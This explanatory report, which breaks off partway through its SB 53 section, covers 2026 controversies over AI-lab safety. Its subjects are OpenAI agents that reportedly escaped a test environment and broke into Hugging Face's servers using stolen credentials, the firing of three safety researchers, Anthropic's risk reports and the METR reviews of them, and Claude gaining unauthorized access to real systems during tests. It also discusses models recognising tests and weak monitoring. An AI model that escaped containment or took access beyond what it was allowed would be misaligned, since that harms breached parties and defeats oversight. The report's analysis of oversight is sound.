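In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, citing reports that the models had exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw with no fix yet, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, complained in an August 10 letter that OpenAI had failed to detect the breach for several days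 and had not released the logs.

OpenAI asked METR to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine internal records for six days, which critics said was too little time and access. METR released a detailed report in late August. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says the report showed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, but called the investigation "brief." As Casar pointed out in a second letter, METR listed as an open question whether the breach was "part of a broader pattern." OpenAI later partly answered that question. By the end of September, it had warned more than 100 organizations about "misaligned agent activity."

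To its credit, OpenAI invited METR's investigators in and gave them the records, and the resulting report was bad news for the company. But OpenAI also limited their stay to six days, which is very little time to investigate an attack whose extent the company was still working out two months later.

On September 12 Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The three researchers later described this as a public commitment to "ongoing, employee-like access." Evaluators with such access would presumably talk to OpenAI's staff every day, and the staff would need to know what they were allowed to share.

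### The leak inquiry

By then OpenAI was already investigating a September 1 article in The Information as a possible leak of its internal designs and trying to find the source. The article was about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Safety researchers call this a loss of monitorability, meaning that people can tell less about what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning.

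Most of what is publicly known about the inquiry comes from The Wall Street Journal. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarized the Wall Street Journal story, the three were asked at a September meeting with security staff to unlock their own phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI fired the three researchers between Monday, September 28, and Thursday, October 1. The researchers' letter of October 8 and OpenAI's statement of October 9 both place the firings in the previous week, and the Journal broke the news on October 1. Free Press Journal dates the firings to October 1, but it may have confused their date with that of the first news story.

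At first OpenAI said only that the "individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three researchers said nothing in public for a week, then posted a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and each gave a short account on X.

### Tomek Korbak

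Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he helped write the company's safety strategy. During the Hugging Face investigation, he was the technical point of contact for METR. He had also worked on why monitorability had dropped in models of Astra's class. He therefore knew a good deal about the leaked article's subject. This gave OpenAI a reason to question him, but it is not evidence that he leaked anything.

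By his account, OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that the company gave "the way I communicated with METR" as its reason for dismissing him. He said it gave him no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing.

OpenAI has not confirmed this, and it didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation when Forlini asked about them. But according to NPR's paraphrase, OpenAI said the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

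Korbak's reply doesn't fully answer the charge. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside investigator can still tell the investigator too much. Suppose METR had asked why OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing. An honest answer might have required Korbak to explain how the models produce their reasoning, which would have revealed part of a secret design. He would have had to choose, possibly during a call, between an incomplete answer and an unauthorized one. Whether he faced such a choice is unknown, because OpenAI hasn't said what it thinks he disclosed.

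### Mikita Balesni

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, the group that worked with OpenAI to study secret rule-breaking by its models. At OpenAI he also took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but the letter mainly defends his attempt to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

He wrote on X that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that he discussed the project with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

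If that is accurate, he did much of what a careful company would ask of him, but he also sent edited company documents to outsiders and relied at least partly on his own judgment of what was sensitive. The letter describes senior people as "supportive of this work," which is different from approving each document. Mistakes were also likely on this subject, since companies can hardly agree to avoid a type of design without describing it to some extent. A record of who approved which document would probably settle the matter, but neither side has published one.

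Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers if it had specific concerns. The company could have done that without making any secrets public, because the researchers already knew what they had shared.

### Jasmine Wang

Wang, whose case has little to do with outside evaluators, interned at OpenAI in 2019 and led a team at the British government's AI safety institute. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help run its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. More than a thousand AI company employees used the term in an open letter in July.

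She says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to the researchers' letter, she had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her mail program showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own. She clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access.

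OpenAI's early statement to the Journal mentioned its policies on "accessing" sensitive information as well as handling it, which fits her account of the charge. The company should have records that would confirm or refute her explanation, including a dated request to IT, a log of the messages she opened, and her note to the executive. If the records confirm it, it is hard to see why the incident justified dismissal. If they show that she read other messages, or waited longer to report it than she says, OpenAI had a strong case. An employee who deliberately reads an executive's confidential mail can expect to be dismissed, whatever her views on safety.

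OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, so there may be charges against Wang that she hasn't mentioned or doesn't know about. For example, the researchers wrote that they had heard rumors of a shared board-level memo but that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

### The Signal chats

About three weeks after the firings, the Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. Free Press Journal's narrower summary says that "some of them" had been messaging him.

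OpenAI did not give these details in its public statements in early October. According to an earlier Bloomberg report, which Nolan cites, some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could mean its computing systems, whereas the Journal's story was about the design of its models. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being The Information's source and argue that they had no motive, because the article damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits.

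A setting that deletes messages is weak evidence of a leak, because people who work on sensitive subjects often use it routinely in case somebody steals their phone. Greenblatt also worked for one of the two groups that OpenAI had allowed to see its records, so contact with him was not suspicious in itself. But OpenAI had reason to object to the setting, because when employees discuss company business in disappearing messages, the company cannot check what they disclosed and they cannot prove that they disclosed nothing.

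Korbak says the reason he was given in his exit meeting concerned METR, while the Journal's story concerned Greenblatt. These may be separate accusations or parts of one complaint about talking too freely to outsiders. The AAUP's rules require a university to put its charges in writing before it dismisses a tenured professor, partly so that both sides know which accusation they are arguing about. OpenAI had no such obligation to its at-will employees.

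### OpenAI's case

OpenAI said in an October 9 statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. A company with a better design can lose much of its advantage if a rival hears a clear description of it, and the company can't undo the disclosure. Even a trustworthy outside researcher could cause this harm by losing a phone or mentioning the design to a friend at another company.

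The company also had a recent reason to fear spies. Weeks before the firings became public, police arrested a Saudi national, reportedly an OpenAI engineer, for allegedly bugging a room where its executives met. None of the accounts connects the three researchers to that case. But a security team that had just dealt with a suspected bug, and then with a press article about a secret design, would naturally search harder and be less forgiving. That makes a request to unlock a personal phone less surprising, though it is still a drastic thing to ask of an employee.

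Some evidence also supports OpenAI's denial that it was punishing people for their opinions. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July call for pacing, and the three don't suggest that the company fired anyone for signing. They also wrote that until the week of the firings, OpenAI had encouraged its staff to disagree openly and to consult independent safety groups. On October 7, the day before the three went public, a research leader wrote in a memo to staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns." An employer that wanted to silence criticism of its safety work would probably not have endorsed the critics' main requests.

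Agreeing with recommendations is easy, however, and OpenAI has shown outsiders no evidence for its charges. It could not have published the details of a secret design to prove that someone leaked them, but it could have said which policy each person broke, or asked somebody independent to look at the evidence in private. The public has only the company's word that its investigation was thorough. Google left outsiders in the same position when it fired Margaret Mitchell for copying files.

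### Clear policies or shifting norms

The researchers' main complaint is that OpenAI punished them for breaking rules that did not exist when they acted. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, they wrote, and "internal policies were being developed in real time." They say Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time and the norms that had governed the company's work with outsiders since its early days. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," they wrote, then everyone at OpenAI must guess what is allowed.

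They overstate this a little. OpenAI's published policy of January 2026 lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so they had notice of the general rule. They should also have known that OpenAI might enforce it against someone who talked to other researchers, because in April 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three researchers outside the company.

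The general rule does not settle much, though, because it depends on what counts as "unauthorized." OpenAI had authorized Korbak to talk to METR, and Balesni believed that senior people had authorized his talks with other companies. They needed a rule specifying which subjects they could discuss with an approved outsider, in what form, and who could quickly decide a doubtful case. The three say in effect that no such rule existed. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but it hasn't published the ones it means.

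OpenAI's reply to the letter tends to support the researchers on this point. Among other things, they had asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with outside safety groups, so that nobody would have to guess "where the shifting lines now are." OpenAI said that it agreed with their recommendations, which it would have had little reason to do if the rules on outside contact had already been clear. The company could answer that its rules on secrets were clear and only its rules on dealing with evaluators needed work. That may be true, but Korbak's job required him to follow both at once.

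Brigham Young University's written limits apply only to professors who can "fairly be considered aware" of breaking them. BYU did not always follow that test, but it is sensible, and it gives different results in the three cases. Wang surely knew that she should not read an executive's mail, and by her account she acted on that knowledge within minutes. Korbak and Balesni could have crossed a limit that nobody had made clear. But if either of them described a secret design to someone with no business knowing it, he hardly needed a written rule to know this was wrong.

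The researchers also warned of a chilling effect. Wang wrote that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why." The evidence for this is weaker than at BYU, where reporters interviewed dozens of staff. It comes mainly from three people who had just been fired and had reason to be angry. But the prediction is plausible. An employee who hears that security staff looked through colleagues' phones, and that one of those colleagues lost his job over how he spoke to METR, may well decide to answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible.

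Such caution would do more damage at an AI company than at most universities. Scholars routinely show unfinished work to colleagues elsewhere, but a safety researcher at OpenAI can't do that with a study of an unreleased model, because hardly anyone outside the company is allowed to know how the model works. Approved evaluators are the closest substitute for those colleagues. They have little time and don't know what the company's files contain, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look. If employees were afraid to talk, even an evaluator with a desk at OpenAI could learn very little.

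The three feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside auditors could see. OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment to NPR. Defending Korbak would have been awkward for METR, since it needs OpenAI's permission to do such investigations.

### The letter from Congress

After the first news reports, Rep. Greg Casar called the firings "outrageous" and promised to demand an explanation. He was already unhappy with OpenAI's August 31 reply to a letter he had sent that month. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been as open as he had asked. In his second letter, he complained that OpenAI had not explained what had happened to the credentials and data its models took,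 and gave the company until September 15 to answer in full.

On October 29 he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firings. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13.

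The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers," a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers deny having passed on any confidential information. They say they were doing their jobs with permission, whereas a whistleblower usually discloses something the employer wants to keep hidden.

The letter also describes something closer to whistleblowing. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its August reply to Casar. If the report is right, the two employees reported an unwelcome finding to the proper people inside the company and were overruled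 for commercial reasons. Constantin does not identify them or suggest that they were among the three researchers OpenAI fired.

According to the letter, OpenAI had since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the lawmakers asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place. At about the same time, OpenAI announced that it had tested new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face breach and that they had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. The result is encouraging, though monitors are easier to design for an attack that has already happened than for a future one.

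By early December, OpenAI had apparently published neither a reply to the twenty Democrats nor the rules on outside contact that the researchers had asked for. Individual members of Congress can't force a company to reply unless a committee issues a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the firings, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same time. Both inquiries concern the security and safety of the companies' AI, not the dismissals.

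The researchers may have little to gain from a lawsuit. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the firings right, and that he would withhold judgment until more was known about what the researchers had shared.

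## Anthropic: public dissent by staff and critical outside review in 2026

About three weeks before OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a researcher quit Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he mostly agreed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and have since presented it as the more careful company, so the researcher was holding Anthropic to its own mission.

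### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns to predict text, announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," meaning AI that far outperforms people and can build its own successors. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

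The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put their views at 169 million five days later, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

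Coxon did not reveal a hidden finding. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had been there for only four months, although Fortune's headline had him working "at the lab" for three years. His posts are good evidence of what many AI researchers believe but weak evidence of any particular failure at Anthropic. He had no safety paper waiting for approval, and he had already resigned when he posted. We can therefore learn something from the case about an Anthropic researcher's freedom to speak, but very little about the freedom to publish research.

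Coxon forfeited his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before the six-month mark, when staff equity begins to vest. This was ordinary vesting, not a penalty for criticism, and Anthropic had begun removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements in 2024. Coxon cited the loss in reply to people who suspected a marketing stunt, saying that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticized OpenAI just as harshly.

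### Agreement from inside the company

Several current employees publicly sided with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He called Coxon "correct" and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," according to the Reuters story *‘AI could kill all humans’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet, presumably for keeping superhuman AI under control. Another Anthropic researcher wrote that human extinction could come within the next few years.

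These employees arguably took a greater risk than Coxon, since they still had jobs to lose and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. No account from that month reports that the company disciplined any of them. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023, and named Hubinger's public support as one way this one differed.

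Anthropic didn't immediately answer the Associated Press, but Amodei soon wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," calling for a slowdown across the industry. Anthropic itself would go on building models. To paddo, this meant that Amodei and Coxon had never disagreed about the facts.

Amodei and Coxon disagreed about what a company with Anthropic's mission should do. Amodei has long defended a strategy he calls the "race to the top," in which a careful company at the front of the field shows the others that they can be careful too. He restated it in October in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted. If Amodei is right, the mission requires Anthropic to keep up with OpenAI. Coxon thought that keeping up would wear away the caution that was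 supposed to justify it.

Charles Curran had told the Catholic Church that some of its teaching was wrong, whereas Coxon repeated the Anthropic leaders' own warning that AI might kill everyone and said they weren't acting on it. A company can tolerate that kind of dissent more easily, because it can agree with nearly everything the critic says and change very little. Anthropic did change something, since Amodei promised in the same essay to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other companies to do the same. But he offered Coxon's sympathizers no power to decide how fast the company should go.

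### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies made a milder argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Published on July 28, it asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, in case that ever became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

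In 2024 only one current employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the Right to Warn letter by name. The two letters asked for different things, so comparing their signatures doesn't show that staff had become much freer to speak in two years. The 2024 signatories wanted their employers to give up some power over them. The 2026 signatories accused no company of anything and addressed their request to the government, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed too. OpenAI agreed in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement." Sam Altman had already told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

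An employee who signs a letter alongside the chief executive takes very little risk. The letter is good evidence that worry about the speed of AI development is widespread among the people doing it, which legislators might otherwise have doubted. But it does little to show that those people could safely criticize their employers, which would take a letter requesting something the employers didn't want to give.

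### What Anthropic claimed in its risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. The 186-page document covers the models the company had by July 15, including one it has no plans to release. Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), by automating AI research, or by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. The company raised its estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low," according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document.

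In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its case for "low" partly on the argument that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do serious harm unnoticed. It also thought undetected, severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior was very unlikely, given its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it had trained these ones, and its tests of them. If a model did misbehave in some of the ways Anthropic considered, it argued, monitoring, restricted test environments and code review would probably prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it listed was that models might recognize tests more often than it believed. Coxon put this less cautiously, telling Axios, "They know when they're being tested."

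In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first report, from February, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text in response, and the review probably improved the August report.

### METR's October review

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

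The reason for this agreement matters a great deal, though news stories could report only the agreement. In a made-up example, a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing it, pursues harmful goals, and gets past the safeguards. Anthropic puts the chance of the first at 1 in 50, the second given the first at 1 in 10, and the third given the other two at 1 in 5, so the overall chance is 1 in 2,500. A reviewer who trusts only the capability figure can still say that the chance is no higher than 1 in 50. If a later model is much more capable, and that figure rises to 1 in 2 while the others stay the same, Anthropic's estimate becomes 1 in 100, but the reviewer can say only that the chance is no higher than 1 in 2.

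METR's agreement therefore applies only for a limited time, and capabilities are growing quickly. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

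Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it redacted nothing and that its comments led only to small changes that did not affect their conclusions. This is evidence of openness, since the company could have stopped a document that called its work inadequate. Still, after Nancy Olivieri's case, the University of Toronto decided that its researchers should not accept such terms from drug companies. Readers can't judge a company's tolerance of criticism well from the reviews it allows unless they know whether it blocked any others.

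The terms then improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news story).

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR could not do this job because it was too small and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. By its own account, some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shared an office building with some of them. An accountant that close to a client could not legally audit it. The October review shows that METR could be blunt about Anthropic despite those ties, so Gyges probably overrated them. The point about authority is stronger, because METR can call the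 evidence inadequate but can't make Anthropic produce better evidence or delay a model until it does.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contains material that the public version does not. Examples withheld from the public led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the gaps in its monitoring system, since a list of them could help an attacker and future models might learn from it. But the omission made the company's safeguards look better than they were, and anyone who relied on the published text would have overestimated them. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known this.

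*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement reflected its best guess, but it omitted how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

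That detail mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and took no payment beyond free use of the company's models. By comparison, OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research six days to look into the Hugging Face breach. But Anthropic kept the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. The assessment says that METR could state its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative."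 Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

This reason is stronger at Anthropic than at most companies, because Anthropic believes that faster AI progress is dangerous. Acting on it also protects the company's commercial lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. METR did obtain the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Google's researchers had no such right when managers softened their papers.

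Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thought this kind of arrangement required too much of the evaluators. An auditor checks a company's accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In Cotra's view, researchers can't develop such methods while they must rely on opaque judgments, so companies should publish the evidence itself. Seligman's committee had likewise left it to other scholars to judge a colleague's work, which they can't do if they aren't allowed to see it.

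### Alarming findings that suit the company

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, credited Anthropic with disclosing alarming things in the August report that it didn't have to disclose. The admissions listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include training a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also repeatedly exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders, a mistake similar to one Google reported in October.

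Skeptics explain such candor differently, having long suspected AI companies of stressing the danger of AI to make their products seem all-powerful. For Anthropic, a frightening result about AI in general supports its case for regulation, confirms that it was right to worry, and implies that its models are very capable. A safety researcher there would probably meet little resistance to publishing a paper showing that language models scheme against their users. Although that finding sounds unwelcome, it would not be, because the company has been saying for years that models might do this.

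On this argument, Coxon's posts and Hubinger's reply are weak evidence of how well Anthropic tolerates dissent. A better test is how it responds to a finding that its own safeguards fail, since the company markets itself on those safeguards.

Anthropic has published unwelcome findings about itself. In May 2025 it released its first models with classifiers, programs meant to block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For the next eleven months, the classifiers did not run on about 133 million chats with Anthropic's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its risk report, but hardly anyone noticed because most of the press led with the misalignment rating. This gives the skeptics' argument some support, since the announcement about dangerous AI drew attention away from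 the embarrassing one about the filters, although reporters, not Anthropic, chose what to lead with.

The company's record on its own hacking incidents is less consistent. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that this error was the best explanation and that the incidents did not point to misaligned goals in Claude, but it later backed away from this account. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed in October that the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic had given legislators the explanation that reflected best on Claude before publishing its assessment of the model's behavior.

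Anthropic published that assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on September 9, the day after Coxon resigned. It reported a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff found the missing transcripts while gathering files for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If an outside evaluator had not asked for the files, Anthropic might well never have learned of the fourth incident.

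These disclosures show that Anthropic doesn't publish only the warnings that help it. But because the company made each disclosure itself, they don't show what would happen to an employee who wanted to publish a warning it would rather keep quiet. The classifiers had been working again for about four months when Anthropic told the public about the problem. A researcher who wanted to disclose a similar gap in a product still on sale would be asking the company to risk much more. A researcher whose experiments suggested that AI was less dangerous than Anthropic says would also be asking it to risk more, because the finding would undercut the reason the company gives for existing.

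## California's SB 53 and other laws protecting AI staff who report dangers

Since January 1, 2026, California law has forbidden AI companies to retaliate against a safety researcher who reports a great enough danger to the state's attorney general. For example, the researcher might have found a dangerous gap in the company's safeguards that managers refuse to disclose. Most of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers what AI companies must publish. Its last part makes some warnings by staff protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer may not punish.

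### Which companies and which staff

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before counts as large and has extra duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only two publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. A month earlier, San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) had called Anthropic one of the large firms subject to the law. AI companies seldom disclose how much computing power they use, so even careful readers can disagree about whom the law covers. Employees can also check whether their company has told them about their rights, which a frontier developer must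 do for covered staff, either with a notice at work or in writing every year.

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees," who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The institute thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Tomek Korbak would very likely have qualified at OpenAI, whereas an economist such as Tom Cunningham would not. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. It doesn't cover directors either, so it would not have helped Helen Toner.

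### What the employee must believe

Under the text passed by the California Legislature, a covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk has made the company's work a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. By catastrophic risk the Legislature meant a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing something on a short list:

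- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

This part of SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a cyberattack that a criminal directs with a model's help, whatever its scale, or hundreds of deaths that happen separately. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had raised concerns about child safety. The provision would probably not have helped her, because a chatbot that harms children one at a time doesn't cause a single catastrophic incident.

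San Francisco Public Press went further and concluded that the law doesn't protect people who report a danger before it has hurt anyone, a reading the statute doesn't support. The statute requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and a catastrophic risk, by definition, may not have caused harm yet. Still, the test is hard to apply, as the newspaper's sources pointed out. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball." A researcher who finds that a model hides its cheating can't easily tell whether this will injure sixty people, six or none, and may keep quiet if in doubt.

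Staff can also report that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, which may be more useful to a researcher with an unwelcome finding. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. A large frontier developer must also follow its published safety framework and summarize its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Breaking these rules is now illegal, so California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach to the government, whether or not they work on safety.

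Suppose a company announces that its new model gave no useful help in building biological weapons, but one of its researchers found in an unpublished test that it did. SB 53 gives the researcher no right to publish the test, but the researcher may tell the attorney general that the announcement was false. The company's defense would be that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, and might therefore have broken the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An OpenAI employee could have made the same complaint to the attorney general with legal protection.

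These rules don't cover most of the research behind earlier disputes. Timnit Gebru and her coauthors wrote about energy use and biased training text, and Cunningham's team studied jobs. SB 53 also wouldn't normally cover a finding that a model hides its errors from users, unless the researcher could connect it to a catastrophe or to a false statement by the company.

### Who may receive the report

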